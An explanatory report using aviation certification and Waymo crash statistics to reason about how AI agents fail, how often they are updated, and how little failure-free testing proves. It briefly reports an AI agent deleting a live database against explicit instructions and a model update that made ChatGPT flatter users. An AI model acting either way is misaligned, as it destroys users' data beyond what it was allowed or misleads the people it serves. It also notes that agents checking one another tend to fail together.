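# Aviation and self-driving safety records as a guide to AI agents: where the comparison fails and what still holds

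## What the aviation and self-driving safety records show

An AI agent is software in which an AI model pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a command line or a database. Companies use agents to write code, manage databases and deal with customers, and some have already done expensive damage. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes how an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database although its instructions forbade it. Agents are too new to have a long safety record, so people who want to predict how they will fail look to older machines. They most often look to commercial jets, which have nearly seventy years of accident statistics, and driverless taxis, which have covered hundreds of millions of miles with nobody at the wheel.

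The prediction is that as systems become more capable, they fail less often but do more harm when they fail. We might expect this because improvement tends to remove the common, easy mistakes and leave the unusual ones, and because people who trust a machine watch it less and give it bigger jobs. Whether the safety records of jets and driverless cars support the prediction depends a good deal on what one counts.

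### Frequency, severity and exposure

Exposure is the amount of use over which one counts failures: flights, miles, tasks or hours. Frequency is the number of failures per unit of exposure, such as per flight, per mile or per task. Severity is how much harm a failure does once it has happened. Multiplied together they give the expected harm:

expected harm = exposure × frequency × average severity

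If a machine's failures become ten times rarer but ten times worse, it does the same harm per task. If people then use it ten times as much, the total harm rises tenfold.

Analysts usually measure aviation safety per flight because most of the risk comes during takeoff, descent and landing. According to Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026), landing takes up about 1% of a ninety-minute flight, yet 35% of the fatal accidents of the past decade happened during it. Measuring accidents per hour would make long flights look safer than short ones for reasons that have little to do with the aircraft.

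Average severity is misleading in a different way, because fixing small failures raises it. Suppose an agent fails 100 times in 10,000 tasks. Ninety of the failures each waste one hour of somebody's work and the other ten each waste 100 hours, so the average failure wastes 10.9 hours. A better version fails only 15 times in 10,000 tasks, with ten small failures and five large ones. The failure rate has fallen by 85% and the total loss has fallen from 1,090 hours to 510, but the average loss per failure has roughly tripled to 34 hours.

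The claim that better systems fail more severely could mean that the average failure does more harm, which is possible even if everyone is better off. It could also mean that grave failures become more frequent relative to how much a system is used, which would be alarming. Testing the second meaning requires a count of grave failures over a known number of flights, miles or tasks, and few fields outside transport have one.

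### Commercial jets

Early jets crashed far more often than airliners do today. The Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit, cites Boeing data that put the fatal accident rate above 35 per million departures in 1959 and below five in 1969. For 2021–2025, the airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), reports one fatal accident for every 5.6 million flights, or about 0.18 per million.

Accident rates by aircraft generation give some indication of how much of the improvement came from the aircraft themselves. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) sorts Western-built jets into four generations and gives a ten-year average accident rate for each. For the two oldest generations, the table shows the last value Airbus plotted, from when those jets still made more than a million flights a year. For the two newest, it shows the average for the decade to 2025.

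| Generation | In service from | What was new | Fatal accidents per million flights | Aircraft lost per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1952 | Dials and gauges, early autopilots | 2.45 | 4.48 |
| 2 | 1964 | More elaborate autopilot and automatic throttle | 1.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 1980 | Electronic displays, navigation computers, terrain warnings | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 1988 | Electronic flight controls that keep the aircraft within safe limits | 0.04 | 0.10 |

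Airbus's "fatal" accidents include those in which somebody was seriously injured but nobody died. It reports that crashes in which a crew flies a sound aircraft into the ground fell by 87% from the second generation to the third, which introduced terrain warnings. Loss of control in flight fell by 91% from the third to the fourth, which introduced protective flight controls. Airbus has an interest in crediting technology, since its own aircraft made 79% of fourth-generation flights in 2025. But the figures for the third and fourth generations cover the same ten years, so improvements in training and air traffic control over time cannot explain the gap between them. Differences between the airlines that fly newer and older aircraft might explain part of it.

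The Boeing summary is more useful on severity. Between the decades 2006–2015 and 2016–2025, the rate of all accidents fell by 35%, while the rate of fatal accidents fell by 60%. The raw counts also show a fall in the share of accidents that were fatal, from about 32% before 2016 (614 of 1,913) to about 10% since then (31 of 306). Some of this change may come from fuller reporting of non-fatal aircraft damage in later decades, since fatal crashes were never overlooked. But a great many non-fatal accidents would have to be missing from the earlier records for the fatal share to have actually risen.

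Deaths per fatal accident have fallen less steadily. Boeing's totals work out at about 48 deaths on board per fatal accident from 1959 to 2015, and about 36 from 2016 to 2025. But figures that the Flight Safety Foundation took from Boeing's 2015 edition imply roughly 55 to 60 for what appears to be the decade to 2014, which is above the long-run average. Boeing also leaves out accidents whose cause investigators have not yet determined. At present that means the Air India Boeing 787 crash at Ahmedabad in June 2025, which killed 241 people on board. Including it raises the average for the latest decade to about 42.

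Either way, average deaths per fatal accident fell from the previous decade to the latest one. With fatal accidents 60% rarer, that average would have had to rise to two and a half times its earlier level to keep deaths per flight unchanged.

The average varies so much because a few crashes cause most of the deaths, a pattern researchers call heavy-tailed severity. According to newmobility.news' *IATA Safety Report 2025* (2026), airlines had fewer accidents in 2025 than in 2024 (51 against 54) and eight fatal accidents instead of seven, yet deaths rose from 244 to 394. The Air India crash and the collision of a regional jet with an army helicopter near Washington account for more than three quarters of the 394. The number of deaths also depends on the phase of flight. Cruise accounted for 10% of the fatal accidents in the latest decade of Boeing's data and 31% of the deaths on board. The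 trend is not towards rarer, deadlier accidents, although someone who had only the 2024 and 2025 totals might conclude that it was.

### Driverless taxis

Jet safety records let us compare older machines with newer ones, while self-driving records mostly let us compare a machine with people. The best data come from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, which operates in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human at the wheel. Waymo publishes the following crash rates per million miles, alongside a benchmark for human drivers in the same areas.

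| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag opened in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo compares its cars with human drivers using the crash reports it must file with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), under an order that covers every operator of automated cars. For human drivers, it uses police-reported crashes and miles driven in the same counties, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most. It then raises the human injury rate, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Finally, it counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes on both sides. A collision between two human drivers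 is one crash but involves two vehicles, so dividing the number of crashes by the miles driven by all vehicles would make human drivers look nearly twice as safe as they are.

Waymo corrects for unreported crashes only in the injury class. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be closer to 75% than to 82%, and the gap between the serious class and the others would be even larger.

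As on Waymo's dashboard, serious crashes fell more than minor ones in an early study by Waymo researchers. Over 7.1 million miles, police-reported crashes were 55% lower than the human benchmark and injury crashes were 80% lower. A later peer-reviewed study by Kusano and colleagues (2025) covered 56.7 million miles, and eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that it found an 85% reduction in suspected serious injuries.

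The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research organisation funded by insurers, found a similar result in its own count for 2021–2024, published in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's rate of crashes bad enough to report to the police was 68% below that of human drivers, and its rate of injury crashes was 81% below. The trade publication Smart Cities Dive gives the rates of police-reportable crashes as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people.

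The institute's results also vary widely by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin. The Austin figure means very little because, according to Collision Repair Mag, the researchers had only about 555,000 Waymo miles there, over which one would expect human drivers to have two or three reportable crashes. For San Francisco, Waymo itself reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes. The two San Francisco figures don't contradict each other, because they cover different kinds of crash and different years and use different benchmarks, but they show how much a headline percentage depends on choices that most readers never see.

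Crashes per mile measure how often crashes happen. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a preprint, instead examines how severe crashes are once they happen. In its sample, 28% of driverless crashes injured somebody, against 66% of crashes with human drivers. Part of that gap arises because about half of the driverless cars that crashed were empty, so there was nobody inside to hurt. When Jang kept only the cars with passengers, the injury share rose to 44%, which removes about 42% of the gap. That comparison rests on 80 occupied cars, and a taxi with a passenger may take different routes at different hours from an empty one. Waymo's airbag data also help address the empty-car objection, because its airbags open whether or not anyone is aboard, and airbag crashes fell as steeply as injury crashes.

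Jang also found that driverless cars have proportionately fewer single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path. Jang used a language model to sort the operators' written accounts into crash types, and its sorting agreed with the structured federal data in about 74% of cases. The finding on single-vehicle crashes holds after a correction for sorting errors. The finding on turning crashes is weaker because the federal data offer no direct way to check it.

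There are larger limits to what the driving record can tell us:

- The serious-injury class, where the reduction looks most impressive, contains about three Waymo crashes against an expected 58. Three events are compatible with a true reduction anywhere from about 85% to 99%, so the result is solid in direction and vague in size.
- Waymo does not report deaths separately, and gives the reason itself: it has not driven enough miles for a significant result.
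- The comparison excludes freeways, where speeds are highest, and none of the cities gets much snow.
- Cars can ask remote staff for help in confusing situations. The record therefore describes a car together with the people behind it.
- Waymo pools the results of successive software releases.

The last of these matters most for the claim under test, because that claim concerns how a machine's failures change as it improves, and a pooled figure cannot separate early software from late. The change from 85% fewer serious injuries at 56.7 million miles to 95% fewer at 271.3 million does not establish a trend, since the cities changed between the two counts and a handful of crashes would erase the difference. The record establishes only that a driver that crashes less often than people on the same streets also has fewer serious crashes, by at least as large a factor.

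The engineers Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University and Missy Cummings of George Mason University, a former adviser to the federal regulator, have long argued that self-driving fleets have not driven far enough to support claims about deaths. Americans drive on the order of 100 million miles for each road death, so even a fleet with Waymo's mileage would be expected to have only a few deaths if it drove exactly as people do. Waymo acknowledges the same limit in its own data.

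Another complaint is that the human benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars. Waymo replies that nobody knows how many miles sober people drive, so it cannot build a benchmark for them. A study with the insurer Swiss Re compared Waymo's record over 25 million miles with that of human drivers in recent models only, and found 86% fewer claims for property damage and 90% fewer for bodily injury. The reductions were 88% and 92% against all human drivers, so the age of the cars explains little of the difference. The study had not finished peer review when Waymo described it, and it covers less than a tenth of the miles Waymo has now driven.

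### Who applies these records to AI

Rabanser and colleagues, who work at Princeton, borrow most directly. They surveyed practice in aviation, nuclear power and car-making, and took from it the idea that a reliable system must do more than succeed on average. It should behave the same way twice, cope with disturbance, give warning when it is likely to fail, and do limited harm when it does. Their safety score is the expected-harm equation without the exposure term:

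safety = 1 − (probability of a violation × average severity of a violation)

Here a violation is a breach of a rule set in advance, such as a ban on destructive commands. Violations of low, medium and high severity count as 0.25, 0.5 and 1. These weights make the score easy to compute, but the worst violation counts only four times as much as the mildest. Real losses vary more widely than that, as the airline deaths of 2025 show. When the Princeton group scored fifteen models, it left safety out of the overall average, reasoning that averaging hides rare catastrophes.

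In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue that established reliability methods still work for AI, but that people rarely record exposure, so incident reports yield counts and not rates. They use such reports to classify causes and decline to compute frequencies from them. They add that an agent's exposure could be measured in task-hours or tool calls, and that this choice matters as much as the one between flights and flight hours. An agent that makes 300 tool calls to finish one task may have a low incident rate per call but a high one per task.

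Some lawyers want governments to set up a board that would investigate AI accidents the way transport boards investigate crashes.

### Five conditions behind the records

Both transport records are evidence against the alarming version of the claim. As jets improved, the rate of fatal accidents fell faster than the rate of accidents overall. Driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, and the gap appears to be wider for serious crashes, though that comparison rests on only three events. Five conditions had to hold for the records to show this, or to exist at all, and they are worth considering before extending the result to software agents.

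Aircraft designs change slowly. Airbus groups every large Western jet since 1952 into four generations, the newest of which entered service in 1988. A ten-year average is meaningful because the aircraft at the end of the decade are much the same as those at the start. Waymo's software changes faster, so pooling data from different releases is a real weakness.

The machines also work in defined conditions. A Waymo car drives in particular parts of particular cities, and until recently stayed off freeways. A jet flies between prepared runways with a trained crew and guidance from air traffic controllers. The accident rates were measured in those settings and may not hold outside them.

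Boeing and Airbus both exclude sabotage, terrorism and military action from their accident statistics by definition, so their rates leave out attacks. That makes sense for judging whether an aircraft is sound, but it would be an odd choice for software that reads text written by strangers, some of whom may be trying to make it fail.

Physical limits restrict how much harm one failure can do. A plane crash destroys that aircraft and kills, at worst, the people aboard and those underneath. The Ahmedabad crash, the worst of 2025, killed 260 people, including those on the ground, but it did not cause any other 787 to crash. A car in city traffic can hurt far fewer people.

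Finally, somebody counts how much the technology is used and investigates its accidents. Boeing could calculate an accident rate over 33.1 million departures for 2025 because airlines record every one, and it will add the Air India crash to its tables once the official investigation determines a cause. Automated-car operators in the United States must report crashes to the regulator. The other four conditions would be hard to check without this one, because nobody could calculate how often failures happen, and the public would know only about those that somebody chose to publish.

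## Certified designs and frequently updated models

Boeing's newest 737s fly under a design approval that the US regulator first issued in 1967, and Boeing has needed approval for its design changes ever since. By contrast, companies that build AI agents replace the underlying model every few months and change the software around it even more often.

### How a regulator approves an aircraft

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves new airliners. For an aircraft's systems, the manufacturer begins by listing what could go wrong with each function, such as brakes that stop working or a control surface that moves on its own. Engineers then rate how bad each failure would be, and the rating determines how rare it has to be. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives these limits under the federal rule on aircraft systems, 14 CFR 25.1309:

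| Class of failure | Typical effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the flight crew | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

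A fifth class, for failures that don't affect safety, has no limit. The catastrophic class also has a rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure seems. Designers have to assume any one part could fail on any flight, which is why airliners have more than one engine and more than one hydraulic system.

The one-in-a-billion figure comes from British regulators who were working on Concorde in the 1960s. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours, and estimated that a tenth of those accidents came from faults in the aircraft's systems. They then assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 ways to fail catastrophically and gave each an equal share:

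1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000 per flight hour

The limit applies to each kind of catastrophic failure separately, and an aircraft that only just met every limit would average one catastrophic failure of any kind every ten million hours. If an average flight lasts two hours, the 33.1 million departures that Boeing counted in 2025 would produce six or seven catastrophic system failures. Boeing's tables show about three fatal accidents a year from all causes over the past decade, so airliners do much better than the limits require. The FAA has kept the limits because aircraft designed this way have turned out to be acceptably safe in service, and it doesn't treat them as targets for the accident rate.

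Software needs a different approach because it fails through mistakes in its requirements, design or code, not through wear as a pump does. Engineers can test a simple system in every state it can reach. Complex systems have too many states for that, so the FAA accepts "development assurance" instead, which means evidence that the team worked carefully enough to catch its own mistakes.

For aircraft software, that evidence usually follows DO-178C, a standard that the industry body RTCA published in 2011. It has five levels of rigour, which match the five classes of failure. Software that could cause a catastrophe must meet 71 objectives, while software with no effect on safety has none. Developers must link each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. At the highest level, they must also show that every condition in every decision in the program can change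 the outcome on its own. Meeting these requirements does not produce a measured failure rate.

The FAA issues a type certificate once the manufacturer has shown that the design meets the rules. The certificate is the FAA's approval of the design and the baseline for judging later changes. According to the National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024), the factory and each aircraft also need their own certificates. When a design has a feature that the rules didn't foresee, the FAA writes special conditions for it.

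Approved technology can take a long time to come into ordinary use. In 2001, the FAA first certified enhanced vision systems, which use sensors to show pilots the runway. Pilots could not use them to land in poor visibility without special permission until a rule published in December 2016 allowed it.

### Changing an approved design

The FAA treats a change as minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, strength, reliability or anything else that matters for safe flight, and as major otherwise. Under the changed-product rule, 14 CFR 21.101 (*Changes to Type Certificates*, Electronic Code of Federal Regulations), the manufacturer must show that the change and the areas it affects meet the safety rules in force when it applies for approval.

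The main exception is for changes that the FAA finds are not "significant". These can meet older rules, in some cases those in the original certificate. A change is automatically significant if it alters the aircraft's general configuration or the way it is built, or if the assumptions behind the original approval no longer hold. The FAA must also consider each change together with all relevant earlier ones. The FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013) explains that the rule was necessary because small approved changes had added up to aircraft that differed significantly from the originals. But the manufacturer only has to re-examine the change and its effects, not certify the whole aircraft again.

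The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-known case of this going wrong. Its engines are larger than those of earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. To make the aircraft handle like its predecessors, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. Pilots could then switch to the MAX with little retraining. In the original design, MCAS worked only at high speed and moved the tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. After flight tests in 2016, Boeing extended it to low speeds and allowed it to move the tail repeatedly, by up to 2.5 degrees each time.

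Boeing had classed an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as a major failure, two classes below catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. The ban on single failures covers only the catastrophic class, and Boeing let MCAS act on one sensor's reading. In October 2018, a bad sensor reading repeatedly activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and 189 people died. In March 2019, the same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and 157 people died. Fewer than 400 MAX aircraft were in service at the time. The FAA then grounded the aircraft for 20 months.

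The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of regulators from several countries, examined the approval in 2019 and criticised the FAA for assessing changes piecemeal, without enough attention to how they worked together in the whole aircraft. The rule did cover this case, since a change that breaks the assumptions behind an approval counts as significant, but someone has to notice that an assumption has failed. The assumption here was about how quickly pilots would react, and Boeing had made MCAS more powerful after first analysing its risks. The excellent record of earlier 737s was no guide to the MAX, because those aircraft did not have MCAS.

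The review of the changed-product rule that Congress ordered in 2020 is still going on. In July 2026, the Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee's *Addendum to Final Report* (2026) proposed new definitions of "significant" and "substantial" changes. A substantial change is one so extensive that the manufacturer has to apply for a new certificate.

### Why airliners became reliable

John Downer, a sociologist at the University of Bristol, argues that testing and certification can't be the main reason airliners are so safe. No manufacturer could fly an aircraft long enough before selling it to demonstrate a rate of one failure in a billion hours. Tests also depend on engineers judging correctly which differences between the test and real use will matter.

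One of Downer's examples is an Aloha Airlines 737 that lost a large section of its cabin roof in flight in 1988. Boeing had tested the fuselage for metal fatigue, but this aircraft had spent nineteen years making short flights through salty air. The bonding between its panels had failed, and many small cracks joined in a way the tests had not predicted.

Hayes and Skogstad (2025), in *From rigid orderliness to barely controlled chaos*, summarise Downer's view that the aviation industry gained its knowledge by flying an enormous number of hours and keeping its designs stable. Engineers learn from failures in service, and those lessons still apply to the next aircraft because it is so similar. Downer calls the industry's reluctance to try radically new designs "innovative restraint".

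Concorde, a radical design that made fewer than 100,000 flights, fits his argument. Its one fatal crash, in 2000, gave it a fatal crash rate of more than ten per million flights, over four times the rate Airbus gives for the oldest generation of jets. One crash is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but Concorde also never flew enough for engineers to learn much from its failures.

Hayes and Skogstad point out that this isn't the conventional view. Other writers credit strict compliance and certification, along with redundant design. The steep fall in loss-of-control accidents after protective flight controls arrived partly supports them, since an industry that avoided new technology would not have had that improvement. Redundancy also protects passengers from the first day of service, before anyone has learned from an accident.

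The 737 MAX doesn't clearly support either side. Boeing changed a very stable design and got a bad result, as Downer would expect. But defenders of certification can reply that Boeing didn't follow the process properly, since it did not fully reassess MCAS after making it stronger.

If a careful approval process makes machines safe, a developer of AI agents could replace its model every month, provided each version went through the process. If safety comes mostly from long service with a stable design, each replacement discards some of the evidence. The FAA relies on both, since it requires analysis before approval but justifies its probability limits by how aircraft have performed in service. Agent developers have no approval process as mature as aviation's, so they have to rely more on evidence from experience, which frequent replacement weakens.

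### Learned and learning systems

Aircraft manufacturers now want to use machine learning, which has forced regulators to decide what counts as a fixed design. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, released in August 2024, distinguishes "learned" AI from "learning" AI. A learned system finishes training before installation and stays the same in use. A manufacturer can train a better version on data collected in flight, but each new version has to go through safety assurance again. The FAA acknowledges that this limits how often a manufacturer can update.

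A learning system keeps changing while it operates, so regulators cannot approve each version in advance. They would have to approve how it learns or monitor it continuously, and the FAA regards this as a research problem.

Learned systems are difficult to certify even without frequent updates. Under DO-178C, engineers trace each requirement to the code that meets it, but a neural network is a large set of numbers produced by training, and no single number corresponds to a requirement. The FAA concludes that its existing software guidance is not adequate for such systems.

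Regulators could instead certify AI the way they certify pilots. In *How To Demonstrate AI System's Safety*, a 2020 opinion piece in Aviation Week, the chair of an industry standards committee pointed out that examiners don't examine a pilot's brain. They send the pilot to flight school and then on a test flight. Certifying AI this way would get around the tracing problem, but it assumes that the system in use is the one that passed the test, and a new model version is closer to a new candidate.

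That article forecast an accepted method of certification by autumn 2022 and a first certified AI component by 2025. Progress has been slower. *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) reports that Collins Aerospace worked with the FAA for more than a year on a modest component that calculates the best cruising altitude. Its engineers freeze the model after verification, so that the same input always gives the same output. The industry panel that Evans covered had not yet settled how to update such a model without certifying it again.

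The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts aviation AI into three levels. Level 1 systems assist people, level 2 systems work alongside them, and level 3 systems act largely on their own. EASA expects level 3 no earlier than 2035, according to Hayes and Skogstad. In November 2025, the agency published its first proposed rules on AI trustworthiness for public comment. According to *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, an undated article in Military & Aerospace Electronics, both EASA and the FAA were still developing their guidance.

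Hayes and Skogstad also interviewed ten experts in aviation safety or AI, eight of them in Europe. One contrasted AI developers with makers of aircraft components, who may spend five years testing a part and then don't want to change it. This expert worried that developers would release new versions before regulators had time to see how the last one had performed. Ten interviews are too few to show how common this worry is, but it fits AI agents fairly well.

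### Cars update faster than aircraft

Cars fall somewhere between aircraft and agents. Manufacturers update their software over the air, sometimes several times a year, and regulators have tried to control this in two ways.

Countries that apply UN Regulation 156, including those of the European Union, regulate how manufacturers update car software. A manufacturer must show the authorities that it has a system for managing updates, and must track which version each car has. Before sending an update, it must determine whether the change affects anything covered by the car's original approval. If so, it must go back to the authorities. If an update fails partway, the car must return to the previous version or to a safe state. These requirements resemble the changed-product rule, but the manufacturer makes the first judgement about each update and can release most of them without waiting for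 the authorities.

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars and regulators step in when they find a defect. A software fix for a safety defect counts as a recall, even if no car goes back to a garage. On 11 December 2023, two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same badly towed pickup truck within minutes of each other. Waymo began installing a correction nine days later, had finished by 12 January, and in February filed a recall for 444 vehicles.

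Updates can also create defects. On 23 October 2021, Tesla released a test version of its driver-assistance software that made some cars give false collision warnings or brake for no reason. Within about a day, Tesla switched off the affected functions and returned cars to the earlier version. It sent out a corrected version soon afterwards and recalled 11,704 vehicles.

The recall system leaves a public record of which software was faulty, what it did and when the company fixed it, though it doesn't prevent such mistakes. With the version history and the mileage, a regulator could in principle calculate a crash rate for each release. Waymo's published crash rates combine its releases, so outsiders can't do this for its cars.

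### What changes in an AI agent

Most current agents are "learned" systems in the FAA's sense. The model's weights, which are the numbers that training produces, usually stay fixed within a version, and using the agent doesn't alter them. In this respect an agent resembles the frozen model in the Collins component. The difference lies in how often developers replace the model and in how much else can change while it stays the same. An agent configuration is the model version together with its instructions, tools, permissions and memory, and every part of it can change:

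- **Model version.** The developer releases a new model, and the company that runs the agent switches to it. The new model may handle the same request differently even if it scores better on average.
- **Instructions.** Someone edits the standing text that tells the agent how to behave. A single sentence can change how it handles thousands of tasks.
- **Tools.** The agent gets a new tool, or the owner of an existing one changes how it works.
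- **Permissions.** An agent that could only read a database gets the right to write to it.
- **Memory and surrounding software.** The agent saves notes that affect its later work, or engineers change the program that decides how much earlier material the model sees.

Agents with memory do not fit neatly into the FAA's distinction. Their weights stay fixed, but an agent that reads its own notes from last week may behave differently than it did in testing last month.

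Anthropic, for example, released its Claude Opus 4.6 model on 5 February 2026 and, as Reuters reported, Opus 5.5 on 22 September. It released versions 4.7, 4.8 and 5 in between, so a new version came out about every eight weeks on average. The company also sells other lines of models, which have their own release schedules.

Anthropic also documented a case where an agent got worse while its model stayed the same. In April 2026, after users complained that its coding agent, Claude Code, had deteriorated, the company published an account of three changes it had made to the product:

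| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default setting for how much the model reasons before answering | 4 March | 7 April |
| Faulty memory-saving change that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April |
| New instruction to write shorter answers, which made the code worse | 16 April | 20 April |

A customer who checked only the model's version number would have missed all three changes. Under aviation's rules, the manufacturer would have had to classify each change before using it and, for a major one, show that the affected parts still met the requirements. Anthropic had no such obligation. The EU's AI Act will similarly require a new assessment after a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system, but most coding agents fall outside that category.

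Responsibility is also more divided than in aviation. The holder of an aircraft's type certificate is responsible for the whole design, even when other firms supply the parts. With an agent, one company may train the model, another may write the agent software and a third may set the permissions. Still others own the websites and databases the agent uses. Each can change its part without asking the rest.

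Developers often sell dated versions of their models. A customer can recover some stability by staying on one of them, keeping its own instructions under version control and testing the whole configuration before changing anything. This works for as long as the developer keeps the old version running. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it withdraws a publicly released model, which is enough time to run tests, but they probably won't reveal a failure that happens once in a million tasks.

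### Do fast updates make agents safer?

Fast updates also spread fixes quickly. Aviation's slower process protects passengers from bad changes, but it also leaves them exposed to faults that engineers already know about. Boeing began working on a correction to MCAS on the 737 MAX after the Lion Air crash and had not finished when the Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed less than five months later. An agent developer could send a correction to every customer in a day.

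However, sending out a fix is often the quickest part of the job. Anthropic took 34 days to reverse the first of its changes to Claude Code, although reversing a default setting is not technically difficult, and 15 days to fix the second. Most of the delay came from working out what was wrong and deciding that it was wrong. OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025, when an update to ChatGPT made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. The update had done well in the company's standard tests and user trials, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April, by which time it had reached users around the world.

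Those faults were noticed because huge numbers of people ran into them within days. A rare fault can take longer to notice. If an agent deletes the wrong database once in a million tasks, its developer may replace the model several times before discovering the fault, and each replacement may remove it, keep it or make it worse without anybody knowing. Fixing the agent also doesn't restore the customer's data.

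Fast updates therefore help most with failures that are common, visible and easy to undo. Developers can fix these quickly, and total harm may well fall as a result. But the failures that remain will tend to be rare and serious. It is much harder to tell whether those are becoming more frequent when the agent changes every few weeks, because each version does only a limited amount of work before the next one replaces it.

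## How much failure-free operation proves a low failure rate

If an agent works for several weeks without a serious failure, its developer learns something about how often it fails, and a short calculation shows how much. Suppose the agent has the same small chance p of failing on every task, and that a failure on one task makes a failure on the next neither more nor less likely. The chance that it completes n tasks without failing is then

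(1 − p)^n

The higher the failure rate, the less likely a long clean run becomes. To find the highest rate that is still plausible after a clean run, set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

If a system completes n trials with no failures, its failure rate is at most 3/n with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it relies on ln(1 − p) being close to −p when p is small. A system with a higher failure rate would get through n trials without a failure less than 5% of the time. An agent that has completed 3,000 tasks without a failure could still have a failure rate of 1 in 1,000.

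Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, describe a safety assessment as two judgements, one about how safe the system is and one about how sure the assessors are. These trade off, so the same 3,000 failure-free tasks support a failure rate below 1 in 650 with 99% confidence, or below 1 in 4,300 with 50% confidence. A company's claim about its failure rate is therefore incomplete without a confidence level. One failure in n trials raises the 95% upper limit on the failure rate to 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n.

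### Reactors, cars and aircraft

Testing can show that software meets a modest reliability target. According to *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, the software that protects the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England was allowed to fail at most once in every 1,000 times it was needed. By the rule of three, 3,000 realistic simulated emergencies without a failure would show that it met this target.

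A low rate of road deaths is much harder to prove. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, took the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and calculated that self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that they were no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to do this. Waymo's cars have driven almost that far without a driver, 271.3 million miles. But that distance is enough only if nobody dies. One fatal crash would raise it to about 435 million miles. Even then, the record would show only that the cars are no worse than the average driver, and showing that they are twice as safe would take double the distance.

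Showing that an aircraft meets the FAA's limit of about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours would take three billion hours without one. If an average flight lasts two hours, all the world's commercial jets together fly about 66 million hours a year and would need 45 years to reach that total. Five test aircraft flying nonstop would need about 68,000 years.

### Why testing can't show the rarest failures

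Engineers have looked for ways to demonstrate very low failure rates with less testing. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center examined the main candidates and rejected them. Their example was a flight-control program with at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A program at that limit fails on average once in ten billion hours, so a single copy would run for an average of about 1.14 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

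Fixing bugs as they appear can lower a program's failure rate quickly at first, but reaching a very low rate this way can take too long to be practical. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of its inputs after programmers removed one bug, on 11% after two and on 0.08% after six. Butler and Finelli extended that trend to the rate their flight-control program would need, and found that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs. Waiting for the last one to cause a failure would take about 340,000 years.

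Testing finds the most frequent faults first, so each improvement takes proportionally more testing than the last. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives an example from the testing of a military-style command and control system. By the 40th failure, testers had run the system for 22 times its estimated average time between failures. By the 130th, they had run it for 70 times the updated estimate. The paper also cites data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Testing will almost never find such a fault, but users will encounter it when thousands of copies are running.

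Separate teams could also write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. In Butler and Finelli's example, three versions each fail once in a million runs. If they fail independently, a system that runs them once a second fails about once in 90 million hours. But programmers tend to make similar mistakes on the same difficult cases. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Without independence, the three-version system could have a failure probability as high as 1% an hour, and ruling that out takes as much testing as a single program would.

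This matters for companies that use one agent to check another. Pan and colleagues report recent experiments in which agents built on the same model strongly tended to fail together, and they warn against multiplying the agents' individual failure rates to estimate how often both will fail.

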